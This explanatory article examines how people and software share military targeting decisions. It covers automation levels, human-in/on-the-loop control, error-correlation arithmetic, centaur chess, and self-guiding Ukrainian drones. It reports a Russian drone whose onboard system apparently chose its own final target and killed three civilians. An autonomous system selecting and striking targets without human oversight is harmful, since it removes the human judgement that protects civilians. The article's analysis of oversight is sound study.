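# Human-Machine Complementarity and Substitution in Military Decision-Making: Oversight and Fail-Safe Controls

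## What do complementarity and substitution mean in military decisions?

In military human-machine decision-making, people and software share the work of making decisions about force. Armed forces use programs to search drone video for vehicles, rank possible targets and draft plans, and some of their weapons find and attack targets without anyone approving each shot. Soldiers, engineers and lawyers disagree over how to divide the work. Complementarity means dividing a decision so that people and machines each contribute what the other lacks. For example, a program might search a month of video and pick out a truck, and an officer who knows the district might then judge whether it carries rockets or bread. Substitution means giving a machine a decision task that a person used to perform.

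Both arrangements occur in two kinds of technology. A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets or plans but does not itself use force. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons. Decision-support systems matter here as much as autonomous weapons, because a person who approves a recommendation after a glance may exercise hardly more judgement than one who watches a weapon fire by itself.

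### One strike, from sensor to weapon

In a hypothetical strike, a reconnaissance drone films a truck parked behind a farmhouse. An image-recognition program marks the truck as a probable rocket launcher, and a second program compares the picture with radio intercepts and the previous day's footage. An analyst adds the truck to a list of proposed targets. Staff officers choose a weapon, a time and a direction of attack, and estimate how many people are in the farmhouse. The commander approves the strike. A crew launches an armed drone, which follows the truck with its own camera over the last few hundred metres. Afterwards, someone studies the footage to see what the drone hit. Soldiers call this whole sequence the kill chain.

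A machine can be used at any link. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, under the new text artificial intelligence (AI) would help close gaps in intelligence, compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target, and shorten the time between sensor and shooter. Several targeting experts also hope for a more modest use, an automatic check of each proposed target against public maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. In the invented strike, such a check might show that the farmhouse is now a clinic.

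Whatever software they use, the people in this chain must follow three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian property or at civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. If the truck delivers bread to the village, nobody may attack it. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A launcher about to fire on a town might justify a risk to the farmhouse that an empty army truck would not. Precautions require them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if the facts change. Part of distinction resembles the classification that image software does, but proportionality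 requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage in a particular situation, and sensor data alone can't settle that comparison.

### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the strike above, the reconnaissance drone's camera acquires the information, the comparison with intercepts analyses it, the nomination and approval are the decision, and the launch and flight are the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the degrees Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale, which in outline runs as follows:

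1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for a report.
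10. It selects and acts on its own and takes no account of the person.

The default changes from not striking at level five to striking at level six. If an operator does not respond because they are distracted, overloaded or unsure, the strike therefore does not happen at level five but goes ahead at level six.

The ten steps fit deciding and acting better than gathering and analysing information, but those first two stages can also be automated to different degrees. A program that draws a box around the truck leaves the rest of the picture in view, while one that passes on only the frames with a suspected launcher removes everything else, perhaps including the children who crossed the yard ten minutes earlier. A person still makes every later decision, including whether to fire, but sees only the frames the program selected.

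Sheridan, who developed the original scale with William Verplank in the 1970s, remarked in 2000 that readers took the published levels more seriously than he had expected. Critics object that a single scale assumes that any increase in the machine's role must reduce the person's. The case for complementarity depends on that assumption being false at least some of the time. Separating the four stages helps, because the search for launchers can be heavily automated while the decision remains wholly human.

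### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers speak of loops more often than levels. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. Timing matters because a stop button is useless if the weapon lands before anyone can press it. The Department of Defense likewise defines operator-supervised autonomous weapons as those whose operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

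American policy also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the specific targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, roughly matches the semi-autonomous category to a human in the loop and the operator-supervised category to a human on the loop. The match is loose partly because the person's role depends on orders as well as engineering. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. However, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Another commander could presumably use the same drone under different orders that take the person out of the loop.

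The phrase "human in the loop" has more than one meaning. The revised US targeting doctrine, as NDTV reported, uses it for systems "in which a human initiates actions" and contrasts these with future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. Suppose a program proposes a strike unprompted and then waits for a person to approve it. A human is in the loop by the usual definition, since nothing happens without approval, but this is much less clear under the doctrine's wording because the program started the process. A Pentagon official's assurance to the same reporters that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" could therefore cover quite different practices.

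### Four systems on the scale

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote about automation in general, so placing a military system on their scale takes some judgement. The numbers below are therefore approximate, and they refer to the deciding stage.

| System | Acquiring and analysing | Deciding | Acting | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Almost all machine | Level 6 or 7 | Machine | On the loop |
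| Target-recommendation tool | Mostly machine | Level 3 or 4 | People, with separate weapons | In the loop |
| Planning assistant | People and machine | Level 2 to 4 | People | In the loop |
| Drone that guides itself at the end of its flight | People and machine | Level 1 | Machine, in the last seconds | In the loop for the choice of target, possibly out of it afterwards |

A close-in gun is a radar-directed cannon that shoots down missiles moments before they reach the ship. In automatic mode it detects, targets and fires at incoming missiles, but the crew can stop it. Whether it belongs at level six or seven depends on whether the crew has time to stop it before the first rounds leave. The Department of Defense names no particular gun, but this one seems to fit its operator-supervised category for defending crewed vessels against sudden or massed attacks. That category covers only "materiel"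 targets, meaning equipment, not people.

The target-recommendation tool takes over most of the finding and sorting, although it looks like the mildest of the four because it cannot fire a weapon. An officer who receives one suggested target at level four sees little of what the software discarded. A planning assistant raises the same problem across a wider range of decisions. It drafts courses of action, which are proposed plans for carrying out a military task, and each draft combines dozens of choices about routes, timing, targets and acceptable losses. A commander who picks a plan accepts all the choices in it. Some companies want to go further. Just Security cites Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and finds it unclear where such software would fall under the US definitions. The directive applies only to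 weapon systems, so it probably does not cover a stand-alone planning tool. A White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but it seems that no revised text had been made public by early October.

The loop terms fit the self-guiding drone worst. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that carries a warhead and dives onto its target, could pursue a target selected by an operator even after the data link failed. Because the operator chose the target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and the operator as in the loop. But if the link is down in the last seconds, nobody can call the drone back when a child runs up to the target. Even so, the operator has made the most important decision, which isn't true of every officer who signs off a recommendation.

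A human's decision to select a target may not remain valid until the weapon arrives. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but does not accept a model of tank as one. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation which scouts detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, the current definitions do not settle whether anyone has selected those tanks.

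### Two senses of substitution

Writers use "substitution" for two different arrangements, sometimes in the same paper. In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) compare combat AI to the elephants of ancient armies, which could fight with little direction but did best under a skilled driver. They argue for complementarity, which they call "complementation", and contrast it with substitution. In their discussion, substitution means using the most capable component alone, whether a person, conventional automation or AI. In their conclusions, it means keeping a person on the loop, "waiting to take over if the AI behaves incorrectly".

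These arrangements fail in different ways. Suppose tests show that a program recognises rocket launchers more reliably than analysts do. Under the first meaning, the army uses the program instead of the analysts, and nobody is there to catch its mistakes. (If the analysts had scored better, using them without the program would also count as substitution, although the term usually describes machines replacing people.) Under the second meaning, an analyst supervises the program and can stop it. Her presence helps only if she notices a mistake, understands it and reacts before the weapon lands. Feldman and colleagues add that substitution systems are only as strong as their weakest component. This makes little sense when one component works alone, because there is no other component to compare it with. It makes more sense for the standby arrangement, where safety can depend on one tired supervisor.

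If complementarity and substitution are defined by task, both can occur in the same job. The standby analyst used to identify launchers and now watches a program identify them. The machine has taken over a decision task, but she has kept her job and acquired a new task, supervision. Parasuraman and colleagues argued in 2000 that automation changes what people do as well as replacing it, and that it can impose new coordination demands on the operator.

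People may supervise the machine under either complementarity or substitution. The design that Feldman and colleagues prefer also has people monitoring, but their specialist operators would compare several AI models and swap them during a fight. Unlike the standby analyst, these operators contribute something the machine lacks while the work is going on. Whether their contribution improves the result has to be tested. Researchers call performance complementary when a human-machine team beats both the person alone and the machine alone, and a sensible-looking division of labour does not guarantee this.

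### Approval without judgement

A system can keep a human in the loop and still substitute for human judgement. In the truck example, the officer who must approve the strike might see only a map pin, the label "launcher", a confidence score and an estimate of civilian deaths below the permitted limit. She has half a minute to decide, and eleven more targets are waiting. The system is at level five because the strike cannot go ahead without her approval. But the software's classification has already settled the question of distinction, and whoever set the limit settled proportionality for a whole class of cases before anyone knew about this farmhouse. The human judgement in the strike came from that person and the people who trained the classifier, none of whom assessed this particular truck.

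She remains free to refuse. If she knows the area, distrusts the label and asks for the video, the division of labour becomes complementary with no change to the software. The loop terms indicate only that she holds a veto, not how much she knows, how much time she has, or whether her superiors expect her to use the veto.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. The officer would show the first form if she approved the strike because of the label, even though the video plainly showed crates of bread. She would show the second if she overlooked a real launcher in the next field because no pin had appeared on the map. In both cases she is in the loop, but her approval adds nothing to the program's output.

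## Why might people and machines judge better together?

An officer can improve on a program's recommendations by handling a part of the decision that the program can't, or by catching some of the program's mistakes because the officer makes different ones. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay developed a military version of the first idea. The second follows from simple arithmetic, and its most famous test case is chess.

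### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which roughly match the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. Prediction means filling in missing information about the present or the future. In the truck example, the footage does not show what lies under the tarpaulin, so the program estimates the probability that the truck carries a launcher. Judgement means deciding how much each possible result matters, such as how bad it would be to kill the people in the farmhouse or to leave a launcher in working order. This sense is narrower than the everyday one. Most people would say that an officer who recognises a launcher by its shadow has good judgement, but Goldfarb and Lindsay would call that a prediction.

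They then use economics to argue that human judgement becomes more valuable as machines predict more. When a good becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, so a fall in the price of bread raises demand for butter. Machine learning has made predictions easier to produce, but someone must still decide what to do about each predicted target. If a headquarters used to examine ten suspected launchers a day and now receives two hundred, it has two hundred risks to weigh.

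The exception is when people can state in advance exactly when an action should follow. One judgement can then govern many cases, and a machine can carry it out. The preset limit on civilian deaths is such a judgement, and limits like it move authority to more senior people. Where the details of each case matter, somebody has to make a new judgement after each prediction, and that person may be quite junior. Goldfarb and Lindsay find the same contrast in medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, but patients with diabetes may need different treatments from one another.

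Whether a machine can take over a task depends on how much reliable data exists and whether people can make the necessary judgements in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement settled in advance** | Machines do well alone (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Judgement difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

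Only one of the four cells calls for a team, so the case for complementarity is narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. The most dangerous cell is at the top right, where a machine has a clear goal and poor information. A Russian drone that killed three civilians in southeastern Ukraine in July 2026 may be an example. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* (2026), people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, but it had no antenna for a pilot to control it, and its onboard system most likely chose the final target using pretrained target categories.

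Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most combat decisions to suffer from poor data, difficult judgement or both, and they expect the enemy to make these problems worse. If a program learns to find launchers on army trucks, the enemy can move them to bread vans, feed the program false data, or park them beside a clinic. Parking beside a clinic makes the judgement harder without affecting the prediction. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they warn that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war even as machines make them more valuable.

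### Which premises depend on the AI of 2022?

Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind systems that recognised images, translated text, planned routes or won games, and they held that machines do not understand why their predictions matter. That premise is weaker now that language models can draft courses of action, compare them and give reasons for preferring one. In practice, software now drafts the weighing of options as well as the estimates, even if the original claim can be saved by calling all of this text prediction. If a busy staff accepts those drafts, software will have become a readily available substitute for human judgement as well as a source of predictions, and the value of human judgement could fall. The economic argument works only if people keep the job of judging, which is partly what it was meant to establish.

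However much the technology improves, people must still have the authority to decide what a war is for and what sacrifices it justifies. A better machine might describe a government's priorities more accurately, but that would not give it the right to choose them. This doesn't show that a person must approve each strike, because a commander could exercise that authority once, in advance. The argument for approving each strike also depends on rules written in advance missing important cases, and how often they do depends on how well the software handles unexpected situations.

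Data is scarcer in some wars than in others. A long war fought with camera drones produces a great deal of footage, so a program may see plenty of examples of common vehicles on a familiar front. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) nevertheless maintains that performance outside the training data degrades unpredictably and without warning, and that a targeting program trained in one environment will make errors with high confidence in another. ARI is an advocacy group, but Goldfarb and Lindsay worried about the same mechanism. Data is probably scarcest on the first day of a new war and most plentiful by the fourth year. Data on nuclear war will remain scarce unless one is fought.

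The premise about the enemy holds even if the AI is strong, because a more effective program gives the enemy more reason to evade it. But the premise favours people only if they adapt faster than engineers can retrain the program, and camouflage has always fooled human observers too.

### The arithmetic of two fallible judges

A person can also improve on a machine at prediction itself, even if she is the worse predictor. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, separate two kinds of gain that people often run together. Augmentation means that the team beats the unaided person. Synergy is their name for complementary performance, which they put into a formula:

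synergy = P(team) − max{P(person), P(machine)}

Here P is performance on some agreed measure. A mediocre player who copies a chess engine's moves is strongly augmented, but the pair has no synergy.

Suppose an officer has to say whether each of 100 trucks carries a launcher. She is right 80% of the time and a program 90%. Their errors are independent, which means that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. On average:

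- both are right about 72 trucks (0.8 × 0.9);
- only the program is right about 18 (0.2 × 0.9);
- only the officer is right about 8 (0.8 × 0.1);
- both are wrong about 2 (0.2 × 0.1).

The officer and the program disagree about 26 trucks. They agree on the other 74 and are right about 72 of them. To beat the program's 90, the team must therefore settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, or more than 69% (0.18/0.26). Settling all of them correctly would give 98 right answers, while tossing a coin would give 85 on average, fewer than the program gets alone. The officer has to overrule the program on some of the 8 disputed trucks it got wrong, and on a smaller number of the 18 it got right. In general, if only the better member is right in a share *b* of cases and only the weaker in a share *c*, the team must settle more than *b*/(*b* + *c*) of its disagreements correctly to beat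 the better member.

Assuming that the person and the machine make errors independently is optimistic, because fog or a good tarpaulin will hide a launcher from both, and they will then tend to be wrong about the same trucks. The table keeps the accuracies at 80% and 90% and changes only the correlation between errors.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Disagreements | Share to settle correctly to match the program | Best possible result |
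|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 26 | 69% | 98 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 20 | 75% | 95 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 14 | 86% | 92 |
| 0.67 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 90 |

In the last row the officer is wrong about every truck that fools the program, so she can only match it.

Several theoretical papers put limits on such gains. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) models each member as reading a noisy signal. It finds that if both members are right 80% of the time, the team can beat them only when the correlation of their errors is below 0.8. This threshold is approximate, because the exact formula applies only to members who are barely better than chance. The paper also finds that gains are harder to achieve when members are more accurate. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether current models have the pattern of errors that a team needs. On a range of real forecasting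 questions, they did not naturally have it, and prompts designed to make them err in different cases from people had only a limited effect.

Settling disagreements well is difficult. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two team members who give calibrated probabilities, meaning that 70% of the trucks rated 70% likely to be launchers are launchers. They prove that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate member, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. The officer therefore can't avoid the problem by adopting a formula such as "trust whoever is more confident". The theorem does leave room for one member to correct only the other's obvious errors, which is roughly what an officer does by overruling the program after seeing crates of bread on the video.

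Yes-or-no questions also understate what a team can do, because the team can be right only if one of its members already is. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out, a team that estimates a quantity can reach an answer that neither member proposed. If the program counts two people in the farmhouse, the officer guesses eight and there are actually five, the average of their answers is correct. Military planning probably allows this more than target recognition does, since a staff can combine the route from one plan with the timing of another.

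### Centaur chess

In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion. The next year Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which a player may consult an engine, a program that analyses positions. The engine was meant to check tactics while the player thought about strategy. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments let entrants combine people and computers however they liked, in teams called centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, even though engines were already stronger than any human. Military writers are fond of the lesson Kasparov drew, reproduced in *AI in Chess* (2026), that a weak player with a machine and a better process beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

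Tournament victories don't prove that centaurs generally played better than engines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances with about as many by engines of the same years, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The centaurs matched the stronger engine's top choice more often, taking 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Even in the best years of centaur chess, their advantage was doubtful on two of the three measures.

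Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to investigate where such an advantage might come from. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong human amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. When the two chose the same move, the team played it, and when they differed, a "manager" picked one. Over 1,000 games against a third engine, with a draw counting as half a win, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored between 0.48 and 0.50. Playing alone, that engine would have scored 0.94, so its chess skill helped surprisingly little in choosing between the partners. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it favoured moves that it could have followed up well but the weaker partners could not. A manager that had learned from results which partner to choose in each kind of position scored 0.54, without even seeing the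 proposed moves.

The gains shrank as the gap between the partners' strengths grew. With a moderately stronger Leela, teams under either manager still beat Leela playing alone, but with larger gaps neither did. An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies found gains even in very unequal teams, by giving the weaker partner a small number of important moves. Real teams have no such oracle, so they can't achieve most of those gains.

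It is hard to establish whether people still add anything to current chess engines. The best place to look is correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines and players may spend weeks on a move. In the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022 after more than two years, Jon Edwards of the United States won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an apparent clerical error and the other from an opponent who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding such cases, The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one decisive game among 120. So many draws could mean that people add little, or that the best engines leave almost no mistakes for anyone to exploit, with or without help.

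Correspondence chess players report that they contribute to the games they play with engines. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player describes searching opening books for mistakes that engines do not easily spot, and comparing several engines whose weaknesses he knew. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* also calls opening research joint work, although the page advertises a database of correspondence games. Neither account compares a player using an engine with the same engine running alone on the same hardware, which would show whether the player adds anything. Researchers seldom make this comparison. Ciancarini and Pareschi found only seven chess studies that evaluated synergy among the 84 they mapped from 2023 to 2026. People may still add a little through preparation and by choosing what to analyse, but nobody seems to have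 shown that they do.

The chess record shows only that a weaker partner can improve a stronger one for a time, provided that their mistakes differ and somebody knows when to trust each. The benefit ends, or nearly ends, when one partner gets far enough ahead. Commanders also lack conditions that helped human-machine chess teams. A chess player sees the whole board, learns the result of every game, and can play thousands of games to discover an engine's weaknesses, while an officer may never learn whether a target was correctly identified. However, war lacks the fixed rules and abundant data of chess, so machines may take longer to get that far ahead of people.

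The analogy also leaves out judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. The rules of chess set in advance what counts as winning and what each piece is worth giving up for it, so both partners in a centaur team predict which move will win. The decline of centaur teams is therefore no reason to think people have less to contribute to decisions about how many lives a launcher is worth.

### Johnson's objection

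James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, thinks that Goldfarb and Lindsay concede too much to machines. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) he denies that AI can "effectively, reliably, or safely complement" people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. His argument draws on the OODA loop, the military theorist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson stresses orientation rather than going round the loop faster than the enemy, which is the focus of popular versions of the theory. Orientation is the mixture of culture, experience and new information through which a commander makes sense of events, and it determines what she notices. Goldfarb and Lindsay match prediction to orientation and judgement to decision, so on Johnson's reading of Boyd, a commander who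 lets a machine do the predicting gives up the most important part of the loop.

He supports this with a view of war as non-linear, meaning that small events can have very large effects and situations rarely repeat. Patterns in old data are therefore a poor guide. A program would have to learn about nuclear crises from simulations, because there are no real examples. People can infer the best explanation for an odd clue and change their approach when the situation changes.

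In a shorter version for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Johnson adds that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will blur under pressure, as stressed soldiers defer to software and governments hurry to get ahead of rivals. He expects that junior leaders would have to be military, political and technical geniuses at once, while generals with live data from the front would be tempted to take over their subordinates' decisions. Because tactical decisions have strategic effects, he doubts that confining AI to the tactical level would make it much safer.

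Much of this fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion that AI makes people more important in war. Johnson also grants that machine learning speeds up and sharpens some standard work, such as logistics, navigation and gathering open-source intelligence. The disputed step is the inference that a machine that does not understand the war cannot complement someone who does. In the truck arithmetic, the weaker member needs no understanding. It has to be right in some cases where the other is wrong, and the other has to be able to recognize those cases. A program can help a commander by detecting that a planned supply route crosses a flooded river, even if the program has no grasp of politics. Commanders' orientation also goes wrong, and Johnson accepts that intuition produces biases and blind spots, so the fair comparison is between a commander with the tool and the same commander without it.

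His point about the blurred line is much harder to answer. A policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, similarly argues that the capacity to decide arises from the interaction between people and AI, and that nobody can understand it by studying either alone. Peter Layton gives an example in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025). Manoeuvre warfare aims to shock enemy commanders into paralysis, which is hard to measure, whereas attrition can be measured by counting the tanks and soldiers destroyed. Layton suspects that staffs who work with software will drift towards attrition because the software can measure it more easily. He thinks this may have happened in Ukraine in 2023, though he calls the idea "conceivable, but unprovable".

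If Layton is right, an officer whose picture of the battlefield comes from a program will start to make the program's mistakes. As their errors become less independent, the pair will move down the table towards the row where she can add nothing. Testing her accuracy without the program would not reveal this.

### The discretion to hold fire

A soldier may decide not to make an attack even when the law of war permits it, as it often does. Joseph Felter told the Carnegie Council (2017) that limiting civilian casualties is always a moral imperative, and his report with Jacob Shapiro presents "courageous restraint" as also part of a winning strategy. Advocates of human control argue that this discretion needs a person. Part of their case is the objection, described by Wood (2025), that autonomous weapons cannot recognise the subtle cues separating lawful from unlawful targets. This is a claim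 about prediction, so better sensors and software could weaken it.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mountain firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led an American Ranger platoon. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, but his men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that a machine might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but that it should not make the decision. He argues that AI computes but does not judge, whereas soldiers in close combat infer intent from context, for instance whether a figure in a window is hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot.

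His story supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. He was free to hold fire, but every report agreed, so he had no reason to. The reports were probably not independent, since men who have just heard that the enemy is near tend to see enemies. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on an analysis of thousands of incidents, describes a similar error by a pilot who linked information about a threat to a place where there were civilians and friendly troops. An automatic check might catch such mistakes while leaving the decision to fire with a person.

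Soldiers can refuse an order, which is a different ability from recognising a target. Kenneth Roth, in *AI weapons systems are already here* (2026), recalls that President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt fell after his army made clear that it would not fire on protesters, and argues that autonomous weapons would have had no such qualms. The soldiers knew who the protesters were, so better image recognition would not have supplied this restraint. Engineers could write a rule against firing on crowds, but a government that wants to fire on them may also control the software. With human soldiers, the government must also persuade them to fire, though this does not guarantee restraint, since other armies have obeyed such orders.

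A veto also changes how one should measure a team. Suppose that half of the 100 trucks carry launchers, that the officer and the program are each as accurate about launchers as about harmless trucks, and that their errors are again independent. Alone, the program strikes 5 harmless trucks and misses 5 launchers. If the weapon fires only when both identify a launcher, it strikes 1 harmless truck and misses 14 launchers. The pair makes 15 errors to the program's 10, so it fails the test of complementary performance if all errors count equally. But the pair strikes four fewer harmless trucks and misses nine more launchers, which is a good exchange if striking a harmless truck is more than 2.25 times as bad as missing a launcher. How bad each error is depends on the situation, and missing a launcher may become worse within the hour if the launchers turn out to be aimed at a town.

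## When might a machine do better without the person?

Requiring a person and a program to agree takes time, and in some engagements there is hardly any. People who favour substitution point to cases where the person is too slow, out of contact, overloaded, frightened or angry. They argue that waiting for her approval in these cases leads to deaths without adding any judgement.

### Seconds to stop a missile

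The argument is strongest for a ship under missile attack. Suppose that a missile is skimming the waves and the curve of the earth hides it until it is about 25 km away. The ship needs 5 seconds to establish the missile's track and aim a gun, and the gun must open fire before the missile comes within 2 km. This leaves the crew

time for people = (detection distance − 2 km) / missile speed − 5 seconds

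Suppose also that an officer needs 10 seconds to examine each track, judge it hostile and approve the shot. All these figures are illustrative.

| Distance at detection | Missile speed | Time for people | Approvals possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 72 s | 7 |
| 25 km | 900 m/s | 21 s | 2 |
| 8 km | 300 m/s | 15 s | 1 |
| 8 km | 900 m/s | 2 s | 0 |

If eight of the slower missiles arrive together, the officer runs out of time before getting to the eighth. For the officer to approve even one shot at a missile flying at 900 m/s, more than twice the speed of sound, the crew must detect it at least 15.5 km away. If a headland hides the missile until it is 8 km away, the officer cannot approve a shot in time.

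A veto also takes time, so an officer with two seconds to stop the gun is on the loop in name only, at least for the first burst. Her main decision was to switch on the automatic mode, though she can still stop the gun afterwards.

Navies accepted this reasoning long ago. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomy, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, mostly with software that follows fixed rules. The standard example is the Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun that an operator can switch to automatic mode when more missiles approach than the crew can handle.

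C-RAM, a related American gun used on land, shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. According to *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023), it can also work without supervision, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each target to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Some crews evidently have time to approve targets even when they are very fast.

The usual reply is that missile defence tells us little about attacks near civilians. An object flying at a warship at 900 m/s is almost certainly a weapon, it carries no passengers, and the crew will probably die if they do nothing. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, there is plenty of data and people can settle the judgement in advance. Neither is true of a truck parked behind a farmhouse, and because the truck may stay there for an hour, people may have time to decide. Even missile defences make fatal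 mistakes when aircraft are nearby. American Patriot batteries shot down allied planes in 2003.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Many drone attacks on lawful targets would fail if a person had to steer all the way. The pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera, and jammers drown out the signal by broadcasting on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose control just before impact. Hills and buildings also block the signal, Ukraine's own jammers interfere with it, and the video can lag two or three seconds behind events.

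Ukrainian engineers responded with drones that guide themselves over the last stretch. With VGI-9, a widely used system, the pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows the signal strength. If jamming begins, he can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. He then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates a lock. Software then tracks the chosen spot and steers the drone into it. The pilot can still make small corrections while he has a link, but the drone continues without one.

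CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, and that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. These claims are consistent, since a drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts per hit on average (1/0.12), and one that hits 75% of the time needs between one and two. But both claims probably come from the same people. The study rests on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the same crews with and without autonomous navigation. The summary also gives a three- to fourfold increase in the chance of success, which is too low for most of the range it reports.

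Skilled pilots reach a hit rate of 30 to 50% without the lock, so it helps them much less. Much of the improvement comes from making novices nearly as useful as experts after as little as half an hour of training. A "hit" here means landing within a reasonable radius of the chosen point, which might disable a tank but not destroy it.

More importantly, the hit rate measures only whether the drone reached the marked object. If the pilot has mistaken a bread truck for a launcher, a lock makes the drone more likely to hit the truck. The software takes over the steering for the last stretch, but the pilot still chooses the target. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays an August 2026 Business Insider interview in which Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that a person identifies the target and marks it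 for the guidance software. He said that all systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop.

A few weapons seem to go further. Ukraine said that some drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases lost their signal, continued along a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (May 2026), the Saker Scout uses computer vision to find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. But more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* agreed that no weapon yet combines navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. The disagreement is probably partly about definitions and partly about the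 difference between what a drone can do and how crews use it.

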